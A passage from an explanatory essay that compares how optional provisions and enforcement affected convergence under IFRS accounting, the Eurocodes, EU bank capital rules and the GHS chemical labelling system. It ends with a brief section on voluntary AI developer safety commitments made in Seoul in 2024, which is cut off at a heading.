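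- Choi, Peasnell and Toniato (2013) found that forecasts for British companies became more accurate under IFRS, but less so in the first period after the switch. That would fit a story in which companies and analysts learn.
- Tan, Wang and Welker (2011) found that foreign analysts' accuracy improved by 16% on average, with no effect for local analysts. Foreign analysts are the ones who should gain most from comparable accounts.
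- Neel (2014) tried to separate comparability from accounting quality. Among 1,861 companies in 23 countries, forecast errors generally fell only for those whose accounts had become more comparable.
- Demmer, Pronobis and Yohn (2015) compared 2002–2004 with 2010–2012. Forecasts improved for IFRS companies, but they also improved for American companies, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

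ICAEW concludes that comparability in the EU probably improved but remained incomplete, partly because IFRS allows choices. It also warns that other reforms made at the same time, including stricter enforcement in some countries, might explain some of the gain.

These findings are compatible with those of Kvaal and Nobes. A French company could keep its old method wherever IFRS allowed a choice and still become easier to compare with a British one, because IFRS changed its accounts on other topics.

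Greater comparability across countries can also reduce comparability within a country. Cascino and Gassen found that listed companies that used IFRS became less comparable with private companies in the same country that still used national rules. A bank that lends to both kinds of company might therefore be worse off.

### Drafting options so that they don't last

Drafters who have to accept an option can still reduce the chance that it preserves old practice. The weakest way is to name a preferred method. The earlier joint venture standard allowed two methods but recommended the line-by-line one, which most British companies didn't use. The IASB later banned the recommended method. In that case, at least, a default that companies could freely ignore had little effect.

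"Comply or explain" makes it harder to depart from the default. Under the UK's corporate governance code, for instance, a listed company must either follow a provision or publish its reasons for not doing so. This works only if investors or regulators read the reasons and object to bad ones. IFRS does almost the opposite, requiring companies to justify changing a method but not keeping their old national one. If the aim is convergence, it would make more sense to ask for reasons from companies that keep an unusual method.

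Disclosure rules keep the choice but can reduce the harm it does. From 2027, companies that group expenses by function will have to give some costs by type in a note, including wages and depreciation. Readers can then partly compare them with companies that list expenses by type, though they still can't work out those companies' costs by function. Similarly, a safety standard that let frontier developers set their own capability thresholds could require them to publish those thresholds and the tests they use.

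If an option has an expiry date, its defenders must win agreement to keep it, rather than reformers having to win agreement to end it. The IASB's 2004 insurance standard was meant to be temporary but had no end date, and it let insurers keep most of their national methods until 2023. By contrast, when the IASB allowed insurers in 2016 to postpone new rules on financial instruments, it set a deadline of 2021. It later extended that deadline to 2023, but the two extra years were still far fewer than the 18 years the insurance standard remained in force.

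### Delay and resistance

One objection is that this narrowing takes too long. The IASB closed two of the 16 options within four years of 2005 and another two within eight, but the next four will not close until 2027, after 22 years. According to IAS Plus' *IFRS 18*, the IASB first discussed the project behind the 2027 changes in April 2016, published a draft in December 2019 and issued the standard in April 2024. The changes will take effect almost 11 years after that first discussion.

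Part of the delay was deliberate, since companies need time to change their systems and restate the previous year's figures, but writing the standard still took eight years. If an option allows something harmful, closing it later does little for people harmed in the meantime. The second view is more convincing for differences that are merely inconvenient, or where drafters can set an expiry date at the start.

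Adopters can also resist. The IASB's predecessor tried to remove the newest-first inventory method in 1992 but lacked the votes, and the ban came only in 2003. Once the IASB has issued an amendment, a country can still delay it or leave part of it out. Nobes points out in a 2011 report for ACCA, another accountancy body, that most countries did one or the other when they implemented IFRS. The EU, for example, made the new joint venture standard compulsory a year later than the IASB had.

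A one-year delay doesn't undo the closure of an option, and a carve-out may not change much in practice. Few companies had used the EU's carve-out on hedges by 2012, for example. Adopters probably have more influence before the IASB publishes anything. The board may leave an option alone because it expects a large adopter to refuse the change, and nobody can count those cases. A regulator with direct authority over companies has less need to bargain, as when the European Central Bank narrowed the options in EU banking rules for the banks it supervises.

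## The case that incentives and enforcement matter more than options

Removing an option changes what companies may put in their accounts, but not how managers earn their bonuses, who can sue the auditor or how many inspectors the regulator employs. On the third view, these factors determine how people apply a standard, so two countries could follow the same text, with no options, and still differ in practice.

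### Local pressures under a common text

Ray Ball, an accounting professor at the University of Chicago, called it naive to think that uniform standards alone would produce uniform reports. He made this argument in *International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS)* (Ball 2006), just as many companies were publishing their first compulsory IFRS accounts. Managers and auditors must use judgement to apply any standard, and regulators and courts must decide which judgements to challenge. All of them answer mostly to people in their own country. IFRS replaced the national rules for listed groups but left most of these local pressures in place.

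Suppose two companies in different countries are each owed £10 million by customers, some of whom pay late. The same accounting standard requires both to record the loss they expect. In the first country, bonuses depend on the year's profit and the regulator rarely reads accounts, so the company puts its expected loss at £200,000. In the second, the regulator reviews a sample of accounts every year and has fined companies for hiding bad debts, so the company puts its expected loss at £800,000. The first company reports £600,000 more profit, though neither has used an overt option.

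Ball also feared that a common standard would hide such differences under a "veneer of uniformity". An investor comparing German and British profits in 2003 could usually see that the companies followed different rules. By 2006 both sets of accounts carried the IFRS label, and the investor might have stopped adjusting for the differences that remained.

### Did the standards or the inspectors bring the gains?

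Early research seemed to show that IFRS helped investors. *Economic Consequences of IFRS Reporting* (Leuz 2008) describes a study of more than 3,100 companies that had to adopt it. Their shares became more liquid (cheaper and easier to trade), but only in the EU and in countries with a strong rule of law.

One measure of liquidity is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which a dealer will buy and sell a share. Dealers widen the gap when they fear that the other side knows something they don't, so better accounts should narrow it. At a spread of 1%, someone who buys £10,000 of shares and sells them straight away loses about £100.

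It is hard to credit IFRS because much else changed in Europe at the same time. A timeline by Leuz (2015), in *EAA PhD Forum 2015 Presentation*, includes five EU directives between 2004 and 2008, on subjects such as market abuse and takeovers. The regulation that imposed IFRS also required member states to take appropriate measures to make companies comply, but did not specify the measures, and only some states overhauled their enforcement. Although the regulation was meant to unify Europe's accounts, it implicitly gave states an option over how to enforce it, which partly explains why enforcement differed.

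Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, used these differences to test four explanations for the gains:

- The switch to IFRS caused them.
- IFRS caused them, but only in countries with strong legal systems.
- They came from IFRS and tighter enforcement together, or from the enforcement alone.
- They came from changes unrelated to company accounts, such as the new directives.

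The data cover 2001 to 2009 and contain 613,752 quarterly company observations from 35 countries that adopted IFRS and 21 that did not. Christensen and his co-authors surveyed securities regulators, technical partners at the accounting firm PwC and a few academics to find out which countries had changed their enforcement. Five had substantively changed it alongside the move to IFRS: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. (The study counts Norway with the EU because it applies the same capital market directives.) All five began reviewing companies' accounts proactively, and some also set up new agencies or raised penalties.

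The timing of annual reports helped to separate the effect of IFRS from that of the directives. A company whose financial year ended in December had its first compulsory IFRS accounts ready for the first quarter of 2006, while one with a June year-end had them two quarters later. A new directive on insider trading applied to both companies from the same date. If liquidity rises when each company's accounts come out, the directive is unlikely to be the reason.

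Across all the countries, IFRS had no clear effect on liquidity. Liquidity improved only in the five countries that had also changed their enforcement, and controlling for the directives made little difference. The study then looked at companies whose accounting rules and enforcement had not changed together.

| Companies | New accounting rules? | Tighter enforcement? | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
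| First-time IFRS users in the five countries | Yes | Yes | Rose |
| Companies in the same countries that already used IFRS voluntarily | Hardly | Yes | Rose about as much |
| Companies in the rest of the EU when IFRS became compulsory | Mostly | No | No clear change |
| Companies outside the EU when IFRS became compulsory | Mostly | No | No clear change |
| Companies in IFRS countries that tightened enforcement at another time, such as Sweden and Hong Kong | No | Yes | Rose |
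| Japanese companies in 2005 | No | Yes | Rose |

The second row is the most informative. If new standards had caused the gains, companies that already followed those standards should have gained less than other companies, but Christensen and colleagues found no significant difference.

Liquidity in the five countries improved by 18% to 23% on a measure that combines four indicators. Bid-ask spreads alone fell by 17% to 35%, which would save the investor in the earlier example £17 to £35 on the £100 cost. Narrower spreads saved investors roughly $350,000 to $450,000 a year for the average company and $110,000 to $150,000 for the median company. These figures leave out the cost of adopting IFRS and of paying for more inspectors, so they don't show whether the reforms were worthwhile overall.

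Strong legal systems don't explain the pattern well. Australia had enforcement much like Britain's, and its companies adopted IFRS at about the same time, but they saw no significant gain. Other EU countries with good regulators and no change in enforcement mostly saw none either, although one of the four estimates for this group showed an improvement. The gains were generally larger where the accounting change was smaller because the old national rules were already close to IFRS, as in the UK, though five countries are too few to support a firm conclusion.

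### How far the enforcement result goes

This evidence makes it unlikely that IFRS alone produced the gains, but it doesn't show that the standards were useless. Stricter inspection may work better when inspectors have good rules to apply, and one version of the analysis gives some support for this. In that version, Christensen and colleagues estimated the effect of combining IFRS with tighter enforcement separately, and found that the combination narrowed bid-ask spreads significantly more than enforcement alone. They found no significant extra effect on the composite measure of liquidity. Japan is the only country in the study that tightened enforcement without IFRS, and its existing accounting rules were already fairly well developed.

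The five countries also chose to tighten their enforcement, and they may have made other improvements at the same time, such as to the regulation of auditors. Deciding which changes were substantive also took some judgement. Denmark, which already reviewed accounts before 2005, could have gone in either group, though moving it made little difference to the results. Becker and colleagues conclude from their review of the wider literature that IFRS adoption probably did have positive effects on capital markets in the short run, but that the financial crisis makes the longer-run effects hard to judge.

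A bigger limitation for studying options is that liquidity measures how people trade shares, not which accounting methods companies use. An inspector can object when a company breaks a rule or makes an implausible estimate, but has no grounds to object to a method that the standard permits. Germany and the UK both tightened enforcement in 2005, yet their companies still favoured different inventory methods. Better inspectors could have made all these companies apply their methods more carefully without any of them switching methods.

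Strict enforcement might even help preserve old choices, because IFRS makes companies justify a change of policy, and a company that expects an inspection has more reason to worry about its justification. Over the next three years, companies in Britain and Germany, which had overhauled enforcement, changed fewer policies than companies in France and Spain, which had not overhauled it in the same way. But Australian companies changed the fewest, and Australia had no new enforcement regime, so this is only a possibility.

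The findings on national choices and on enforcement are therefore fairly easy to reconcile. The options may determine which methods companies use, and enforcement determines how far investors can rely on the resulting figures.

### Companies that adopt only the label

Incentives also differ between companies in the same country. Companies have a lot of discretion in how they carry out IFRS. *Adopting a Label* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes "label" adopters, which change very little and adopt the standards mainly in name, from "serious" adopters, which switch as part of a wider effort to be more open with investors.

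Nobody can observe seriousness directly, so the researchers inferred it from other changes around the time of the switch. One approach was to estimate each company's incentives to report openly by combining six characteristics into a single score: size, debt, profitability, market value relative to book value, foreign sales, and the proportion of shares held by insiders. A company expanding abroad and in need of outside investors, for instance, has more reason to publish informative accounts than a family firm that borrows from a local bank.

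Among companies that adopted IFRS voluntarily, average liquidity and the average cost of capital (the return that investors demand) often did not change. Daske and colleagues found that liquidity rose and the cost of capital fell for serious adopters, but not for label adopters. The results were similar when IFRS became compulsory.

All these companies had the same text and the same options, so the text can't explain why some gained and others didn't. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of IFRS on the serious adopters. A company that has decided to attract foreign investors will probably hold more meetings with analysts and publish more forecasts, so its shares might have become more liquid even under its old national rules. According to the study, the measured effects reflect companies' wider reporting strategies as well as the standards.

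Whether a company keeps its old accounting methods is a poor test of whether it takes a standard seriously, so label adopters may not be the companies that use every option to keep theirs. A company could keep its old inventory method because the method suits its business and still report far more openly than before. Another could switch every policy to match its foreign competitors and then make self-serving estimates.

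### Do accountants judge differently when nothing is at stake?

If national habits and pressures affect everything accountants do, they should affect judgements as well as explicit choices. Wehrfritz and Haller tested this by giving German and British accountants identical cases under IFRS. National differences appeared in only one of the three cases. The accountants disagreed a good deal, but mainly with others in their own country. Earlier studies, including those of Kvaal and Nobes, had found clear national differences on explicit options.

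This contrast favours the view that the options themselves matter. Judgements are harder to check than choices of method, so a company that wanted to keep its national habits could do so more safely in its judgements. If those habits were strong, we would expect the national gap to be at least as wide for judgements as for options. A narrower gap suggests that explicit options preserve national practice more than vague wording does. An option names the old national method in the text, so a company can carry on as before and still say that it complies. Accountants may have no established national reading of a word such as "probable" to keep. If so, removing explicit options would remove much of the national difference, and we would have less reason to fear that it would reappear in companies' estimates.

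Three cases can't establish this, however. If national differences affected 80% of all accounting judgements, a random selection of three would still include at most one affected judgement about 10% of the time. If they affected only 10% of judgements, a selection of three would include at least one about 27% of the time. Finding a difference in one case out of three is therefore compatible with such differences being either common or rare. The wide disagreement within each country also makes it harder to detect a modest gap between the two countries.

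Other research has found national differences in how accountants read the standards. *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* describes an experiment on how American accountants and two groups of German-speaking accountants, one reading in German and the other in English, interpreted the words for uncertainty in international standards. The three groups' interpretations differed significantly. Translation explained part of this, but differences in language and culture had a more pervasive effect. Reisloh (2011), in *Influence of National Culture on IFRS Practice*, linked differences in how French, German and British companies applied IFRS to national culture, although Wehrfritz and Haller read those results as showing almost no national differences in measurement.

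A survey also leaves out most of the incentives Ball was writing about. An accountant answering a hypothetical case has no bonus to protect, no client to please and no regulator checking the answer. The German and British cases therefore mainly test training and culture. Even if accountants from both countries give similar answers, their companies might still report differently when money is involved. The result is evidence against the idea that national habits shape all judgements, but it has little bearing on whether incentives affect how companies report.

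### Voluntary programmes with and without outside checks

Some common standards have no legal force. The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to commit to codes of good environmental and safety management, but in its early years the programme had no explicit sanctions for those that did not meet them.

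King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the pollution records of members and non-members of an industry self-regulation programme and found that members improved more slowly. This fits the incentive view well, because a company could benefit from the programme's reputation whether or not it cut its own pollution. A member that spent heavily on cleaner plants also improved the reputation of members that spent nothing.

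Responsible Care's codes described management practices and left companies much freedom over how much pollution to cut. The poor results might have come from the lack of sanctions, from that freedom, or from both. Responsible Care shows that a shared commitment can fail to improve practice, but it doesn't show which of these factors caused the failure.

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, gives adopters similar freedom. It requires an organisation to set its own environmental objectives, keep a system for pursuing them and review the results. It contains no pollution limits, so a clean factory and a dirty one can both be certified. A rule on AI safety frameworks might similarly require thresholds without fixing their level. Unlike the early Responsible Care programme, ISO 14001 has outside auditors who can refuse to certify an organisation.

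*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Those with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than those without one. The difference remained after adjustments for each facility's compliance record and for the likelihood that better-run facilities would seek certification, though no such adjustment is perfect when companies choose whether to join.

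This is evidence that a standard full of choices can change behaviour. Outside audits are a plausible reason why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care, but the programmes also covered different industries and attracted companies with different motives. Plants can also improve on average without converging. If one certified plant cuts its emissions from 100 tonnes to 90 and another from 50 to 45, both have improved by 10%, but the first still emits twice as much as the second.

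### How to tell the explanations apart

The two explanations are hard to separate because an option and an incentive often work together. An option made it legal for British companies to choose where to put interest in the cash flow statement, and the chance to report a higher operating cash flow seems to have influenced which companies used it. Cases where only the option or only the incentive changed would provide useful evidence.

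| What changes | If options matter more | If incentives and enforcement matter more |
|---|---|---|
| The standard-setter removes an option, with enforcement unchanged | Differences shrink and stay small | Companies get the old result through judgements, or ignore the rule |
| A regulator tightens enforcement, with the text unchanged | Most differences remain, because the methods are still legal | Differences shrink, especially in estimates and compliance |
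| One method becomes more profitable, with text and enforcement unchanged | Most companies keep their old method | Companies with the most to gain switch |

Studies of liquidity provide only indirect evidence on the second row. A better test would compare companies' methods and estimates before and after a country that already used IFRS tightened enforcement, as Sweden did in 2007. If the estimates moved closer to those of foreign competitors but the choice of methods did not change, both explanations would be right about different parts of the accounts.

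For the first row, the IASB's ban on line-by-line accounting for joint ventures offers a good test, because the method is still allowed for joint operations. Researchers could collect the contracts of companies that used the method before the ban and ask independent accountants to classify each business without knowing how the company had classified it. If the two sets of classifications mostly matched, the new rule would have changed practice as intended. If companies claimed far more joint operations than the accountants did, particularly in countries with weak enforcement, they would have used their judgement in classifying businesses to keep the old option.

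## Whether governments keep their own practice when a common rule lets them choose

A government that uses an option decides for every company under its authority, so one choice can keep a whole country's practice in place. Governments also choose options for different reasons than companies do. They need rules on roof strength to suit the local snowfall, and they may relax rules on bank capital to help their own banks compete abroad. Researchers have counted how governments used the options in Europe's building design standards, the EU's capital rules for banks and the UN's system for labelling chemicals.

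### Building design: the Eurocodes

The Eurocodes are ten European standards, in 58 parts, for checking that buildings and bridges are strong and stable enough. CEN had published all the parts by 2007. They contain about 1,500 "nationally determined parameters", which are values or methods that each state sets for itself. Sousa (2023), in slides for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), attributes these parameters to differences in geography and climate, in engineers' design cultures, and in the levels of safety that governments require. Some of these options would therefore exist even if every country had the same design culture.

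The drafters recommended a value or method for 839 of the parameters. In 2003 the Commission asked member states to depart from these recommendations only where local conditions or specific levels of protection made it necessary. It could not require this because member states still decide on the safety of buildings, as the Joint Research Centre explains.

Public authorities in the EU must allow the Eurocodes in tenders, and anyone who proposes another method has to show that it is technically equivalent. These rules give engineers good reasons to use the Eurocodes, but they give states no reason to accept the recommended values. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Nationally Determined Parameters*, an engineer must use the parameters of the state where the building will stand, so a design in France that uses French values is as much a Eurocode design as one that uses the recommended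 values.

Countries mostly accepted the values recommended in the Eurocodes, even where they could choose their own. Sousa, Dimova and colleagues (2019), in *State of harmonised use of the Eurocodes*, analysed the choices that 30 countries had entered in a JRC database by November 2018. Countries had accepted the recommended value in 11,813 of the 16,089 choices where there was one, or 73%. Every country that reported a choice accepted the recommendation on 72 of the 839 parameters.

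Acceptance rates varied widely between countries. Lithuania accepted 94% of the recommendations, Slovenia 91% and Latvia 90%, compared with 53% for France and 47% for the UK. Sousa and colleagues think the countries with the lowest rates, which also include Denmark, most probably wanted to keep their national design traditions.

The figures for different materials support this explanation. France accepted 73% of the recommendations and the UK 77% for structures that combine steel and concrete, where national design traditions were weak. The UK accepted only 9% for masonry, and Denmark accepted 7% for timber. If British officials had simply distrusted European recommendations, we would expect low UK acceptance for every material. Across all countries, acceptance was lowest, at 50%, for foundations and other work in the ground, where national practices had differed greatly before the Eurocodes.

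However, an acceptance rate doesn't directly measure whether states kept their old practice. One state may have accepted a value because it already used it, while another may have rejected a value in favour of something new. A better test would compare each choice with the state's old building code, which the JRC's analysis doesn't do.

The acceptance rate also does not show how often two countries agree. If Lithuania and the UK made choices on the same parameters, both accepted the recommendation on between 41% and 47% of them. On the same assumption, the UK and France both accepted it on anywhere from 0% to 47%. Two countries can also agree on a value that nobody recommended.

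Acceptance also fell slightly, from 75.1% in 2014 to 73.4% in 2018, whereas it should have risen if states were gradually converging on the recommendations. But countries were still entering old choices during those years. Germany, for example, went from 2% to 78% of its expected entries in about a year. The average therefore mixes revised choices with late reports, and four years is a short time for states to revise their building rules.

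Some countries went beyond the choices the standard allowed. The parameter that adjusts wind loads for the season is meant to be a single number, but five of the 20 countries that reported a choice supplied different values for different months.

### How one choice changes a column

The formula for combining loads is one national choice that affects safety. A column in a building carries permanent loads, such as the weight of the floors, and imposed loads, such as people and furniture. The designer multiplies each load by a safety factor and makes the column strong enough for the total. A state can require either a single formula or a pair, and with a pair the designer uses whichever formula gives the larger result. The pair takes into account that both kinds of load are unlikely to reach extreme values together.

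Suppose a column carries a permanent load of 600 kilonewtons (about 60 tonnes) and an imposed load of 400 kilonewtons. The calculation with the recommended factors is as follows.

| Formula | Calculation | Design load |
|---|---|---|
| Single formula | 1.35 × 600 + 1.5 × 400 | 1,410 |
| Pair, first formula | 1.35 × 600 + 1.5 × 0.7 × 400 | 1,230 |
| Pair, second formula | 0.85 × 1.35 × 600 + 1.5 × 400 | 1,289 |

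A state that chooses the pair of formulas therefore lets the designer use a column about 9% weaker. Of the 20 countries in one analysis, seven required the single formula, three required the pair and two used a variant of the pair. The other eight allowed either, leaving the choice to the designer.

The Joint Research Centre has also studied how national choices affect safety, using a reliability index that rises as the chance of failure falls. The Eurocodes' minimum target for most buildings is 3.8, which means about a 1 in 14,000 chance of failure over 50 years. The target for concert halls, where a collapse could kill many people, is 4.3, or about 1 in 120,000. These probabilities come from a model of uncertain loads and materials, not from counts of collapses.

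For a steel column in a concert hall, with imposed loads making up 40% of the total, the single formula gives a reliability index of 4.4 and the pair of formulas gives 3.8. A column designed with the pair is therefore roughly 13 times as likely to fail and misses the target, even though the state has accepted every recommended number.

The results for a steel column in an office building, with the same proportion of imposed load, show why counting accepted recommendations can mislead.

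| Values used | Recommendations accepted | Index with single formula | Index with pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended values | All | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Lithuania | 94% | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| UK | 47% | 4.9 | 4.7 |

Among the 20 countries that had entered more than 73% of their expected choices, Lithuania accepted the largest share of the recommendations, yet its office column is much less reliable than the recommended one. The few values Lithuania set for itself must include some that matter a great deal for this column. The UK rejected more than half of the recommendations, but many of the values it changed evidently don't affect the column, which is at least as reliable as the recommended one.

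The index ranged from 2.9 to 6.8 across the materials and building types that the JRC studied. That range overstates the effect of national choices because it also reflects differences between types of structure. The lowest figure is for a Latvian composite floor slab and the highest is for a British masonry wall. Most ordinary buildings met the target.

In 2012 the Commission asked CEN to prepare a second generation of Eurocodes with fewer national parameters. The easiest options to remove would be the 72 for which every reporting country had accepted the recommendation, but removing them would hardly change what engineers do now. The IASB's pension rule had a similarly limited effect.

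CEN could reduce differences in national practice much more by removing options where states still disagree. For example, only two of 24 countries accepted the recommended floor loads for homes, offices and shops. But Sousa and colleagues warn that even a widely accepted value may have to stay optional, because many parameters concern safety, for which each government is responsible.

### Bank capital before the 2008 crisis

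Bank capital is, roughly, the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. In 2004 an international committee of banking supervisors agreed on capital rules called Basel II, which the EU put into law through two directives in 2006. *Rules and discretion(s) in prudential regulation and supervision* (Maddaloni and Scopelliti, 2019) counts 152 options and discretions that these directives gave national authorities.

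Maddaloni and Scopelliti (2019), in *Prudential regulation, national differences and banking stability*, a summary of their research, distinguish two kinds of optional provision in banking rules. Regulatory flexibility lets an authority relax a rule for every bank in the country, while supervisory discretion lets a supervisor relax a rule for a particular bank after looking at its case. Under regulatory flexibility, for example, an authority could let more days pass before a bank had to treat an unpaid loan as in default, or could apply a lower risk weight to short-term loans between banks.

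A risk weight determines how much capital a bank needs for a loan. Suppose a bank lends €100 million to another bank and must hold capital equal to 8% of the weighted amount. With a weight of 50%, it needs €4 million of capital. If the authority cuts the weight to 20%, the loan is just as risky, but the lender needs only €1.6 million and can use the difference to support more lending.

Unlike most options in accounting, these mainly push practice toward leniency. A company that picks one inventory method over another gains little, but a national authority that picks the lenient treatment makes its own banks cheaper to run, which gives other countries a reason to follow. Policymakers had promoted common EU rules partly to prevent such a race to the bottom.

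Maddaloni and Scopelliti gave each country one point for every option it used to treat banks more leniently, and examined which banks needed public support in the crisis. Each extra point was associated with a 0.44 percentage point increase in a bank's probability of needing support. If the relationship is the same at every level, banks in a country that used 20 more of these options than its neighbour would have been 8.8 percentage points more likely to need support. The result was broadly similar for capital injections, guarantees and emergency loans.

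Where authorities had relaxed rules for everyone, banks held fewer assets that they could sell quickly. Where supervisors had more power to make exceptions, banks held more of these assets, mainly government bonds, and lent less relative to their size. This did not necessarily make them safer, because government bonds became a serious source of risk in some countries a few years later. Under both kinds of leniency, the part of banks' non-lending income that the lenient rules explained was associated with a higher chance of a bailout.

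This is reasonable evidence that the options mattered, but it doesn't establish how much. A government that is friendly to its banks may both relax their rules and rescue them quickly, in which case the options would predict bailouts without causing them. Countries also differed in many other ways before 2008, such as how fast house prices had risen. And although the study covers many banks, the lenient options vary only between countries, so it has far fewer independent comparisons than banks.

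The directives allowed national authorities to continue their old practice. According to the study, the options were included partly to accommodate existing differences between national banking systems, and the authorities' choices partly reflected their earlier approaches to regulation. This supports the view that options preserve existing practice. But an authority that wanted to help its banks compete would often have made the same choices, so the choices alone don't show whether authorities were following habit or responding to incentives.

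In 2011 the European Banking Authority suddenly and substantially raised capital requirements. Mosk (2021), in *Supranational rules, national discretion?*, studied how national authorities responded and concluded that their discretion can undermine such supranational rules in practice. This finding is closer to the enforcement view, because it concerns how an authority treats its banks after someone else has written the rule.

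### How the European Central Bank took over the choices

After the crisis, the EU replaced much of the old framework with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, though the 2013 package still contained many national options. The more important change for large banks came in November 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) began directly supervising the largest banks in the euro area and so took over the options that EU law gives to supervisors.

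In March 2016 the ECB issued Regulation 2016/445 and a guide on how it would use the options that EU banking law gives supervisors. One option let supervisors allow 180 days, rather than 90, before a bank had to treat certain overdue loans as in default. The ECB required the banks it directly supervised to use 90 days, whatever their national authority had allowed before. In a 2017 guideline, it told national supervisors to make many of the same choices for smaller banks.

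EU law still contained these options, but one supervisor now used them for banks in many countries, so a national authority could no longer preserve its old practice for its largest banks. The effect of an option therefore depends on who holds it as well as on what it permits.

The ECB could not exercise options that belong to national parliaments or governments rather than to supervisors. It also kept discretion to treat individual banks differently, which a guide can make more consistent but cannot remove. The pre-crisis research does not show that the narrowing made banks safer. Other reforms raised capital requirements in the same years, so a simple comparison of banks before and after 2016 would overstate the effect of the ECB's choices.

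### Chemical labels and the "building block" approach

Before countries had a common system for labelling chemicals, the same substance could carry very different warnings. *A Comparison of Mandatory and Voluntary Approaches* (Ta, Mokhtar and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a chemical that kills half the test animals at a dose of 257 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The EU classified such a chemical as "harmful", while India classified it as "non-toxic".

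The Globally Harmonized System (GHS), which a UN expert committee adopted in 2002, sets common criteria for classifying chemical hazards by type and severity. A chemical in the third of its five categories of acute oral toxicity carries the label "toxic if swallowed". Any government that adopts those categories has to accept the cut-offs between them.

The GHS lets governments choose which hazard classes and categories to adopt, and calls these "building blocks". Within a class, governments should include the most severe category and leave no gaps. For acute toxicity, a government could adopt categories 1 to 4 or 1 to 5, but not 1, 2 and 5. This is more careful drafting than a free choice because governments that adopt a class can differ only over the least severe category they include.

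The EU made the system binding from 2008 but left out seven categories, almost all of them the mildest in their class. One was category 5 of acute toxicity, which covers substances with a lethal dose between 2,000 and 5,000 milligrams per kilogram. The EU's earlier rules had also stopped at 2,000, so the option to omit category 5 let it keep its old upper limit. The common cut-offs still changed the warnings on more toxic substances.

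Jurisdictions can also go further than the GHS. *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses* notes that the EU requires extra warnings for chemicals that may disrupt hormones. The EU is also stricter about some mixtures because its cut-off for counting a highly toxic ingredient is 0.1%, while the GHS cut-off is 1%. If such an ingredient makes up 0.5% of a mixture, the EU normally counts it when classifying the mixture, but a government that follows the GHS would usually ignore it.

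Trade gave governments a reason to adopt a common voluntary system for classifying chemicals, though not necessarily to classify each chemical the same way. Consultants told the European Commission in 2006 that a delay would cost the EU about €224 million in exports and €184 million in imports.

### The same chemical on four lists

*Classified Chemicals in Accordance with the Globally Harmonized System* (Yazid, Ta and Mokhtar, 2020) compares the official chemical lists of the EU, Japan, Malaysia and New Zealand for three serious hazards, using Malaysia's list of 229 chemicals as the reference. The table shows how many chemicals had the same classification on all four lists in mid-2018.

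| Hazard | Chemicals compared | Same on all four lists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 143 | 77 | 54% |
| Mutations in reproductive cells | 146 | 96 | 66% |
| Harm to fertility or the unborn child | 145 | 53 | 37% |

The building blocks probably explain little of this disagreement, since Yazid and colleagues describe the blocks that different countries have adopted as "almost similar". They point instead to differences in the data that officials used and in how experts interpreted them. The GHS encourages the use of existing data but doesn't specify their source, so two authorities can apply the same test to different studies and reach different answers.

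This is a covert option, and it seems to have produced more disagreement than the overt one. Wehrfritz and Haller found the opposite when they tested German and British accountants. One possible reason is that the accountants all had the same facts, whereas the chemical authorities could also choose their evidence.

Part of the disagreement, however, may come from gaps in the lists, because chemicals missing from one of the other lists stayed in the comparison. Japan had classified only 1,407 chemicals, compared with 4,251 for the EU and about 5,000 for New Zealand. For harm to fertility or the unborn child, the other three jurisdictions agreed on another 52 chemicals and only Japan differed. But the study also treated two levels of the most severe category as one, which hides some disagreement.

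Malaysia and the EU agreed on at least 98% of the classifications for each hazard. Yazid and colleagues suggest that Malaysia, which had limited technical resources, may have drawn on other jurisdictions' lists. Copying the EU's list would explain the match better than two groups of experts separately reaching the same conclusions. Malaysia still classified a few chemicals, including formaldehyde, differently from the other jurisdictions.

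Because labels differ, a worker who handles a chemical in one country may see a cancer warning that is missing in another. The study didn't examine whether workers used different protection or became ill more often as a result.

Classifications can also differ within the EU. Authorities set a binding classification for some substances, but companies classify others themselves and notify the EU's chemicals agency, according to *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification*. A common international list would remove much of this freedom for the chemicals on it. A UN training institute raised the idea in 2008, after finding that the solvent toluene's classification differed across four existing lists. Most experts and industry representatives supported a non-binding list in 2017, but the UN committee didn't discuss it at its session a year later.

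### Does a central supervisor explain the difference?

States accepted nearly three-quarters of the recommended Eurocode values, although nobody could overrule their choices. Countries also adopted similar GHS building blocks without a central supervisor, and Malaysia's list came to match the EU's in the same way. A recommended value or a ready-made list can be enough to align national practice when governments have no strong tradition of their own or lack the staff to repeat the work. Recommendations had much less effect where traditions were strong, as in British masonry design.

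A central supervisor matters more when each government gains from departing from the common rule. A state that accepts weaker columns mostly puts its own residents at risk, so it has some reason to be careful. Relaxing bank rules helps a state's own banks immediately, while a later failure may also hurt depositors, lenders and taxpayers in other countries. If the 2006 directives had only recommended the strict treatment for each option, a government competing for banking business could still have ignored it.

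Researchers could use the ECB's takeover to test this. Between October 2016, when most of the ECB's choices took effect, and the 2017 guideline, large and small banks in the same country followed the same EU law but had different supervisors. If large banks' treatment of overdue loans converged across countries while small banks kept their national limits, the supervisor would be the likely cause. Small banks differ from large ones in other ways, so researchers would also need to compare how both groups treated these loans before 2016.

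Yazid and colleagues found that experts in the four jurisdictions classified many chemicals differently, even though their criteria were already similar. A supervisor that only chose the criteria would therefore not solve the problem. To remove the differences, a central body would have to choose the evidence or publish the classifications itself, as the EU does for some substances.

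## Whether voluntary commitments have narrowed differences between AI developers

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made the same voluntary promises about severe risks from their most capable models. Each promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and a plan for what to do if a model reached one, but each company could decide what its thresholds and plan would be. The promises resemble ISO 14001 in this respect, but they lack its outside auditors.

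More companies now have published safety frameworks, and many of these frameworks use the same headings. There is much less evidence that their thresholds have moved closer together. Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had frameworks in 2024, have since given themselves more freedom to proceed if their competitors do.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

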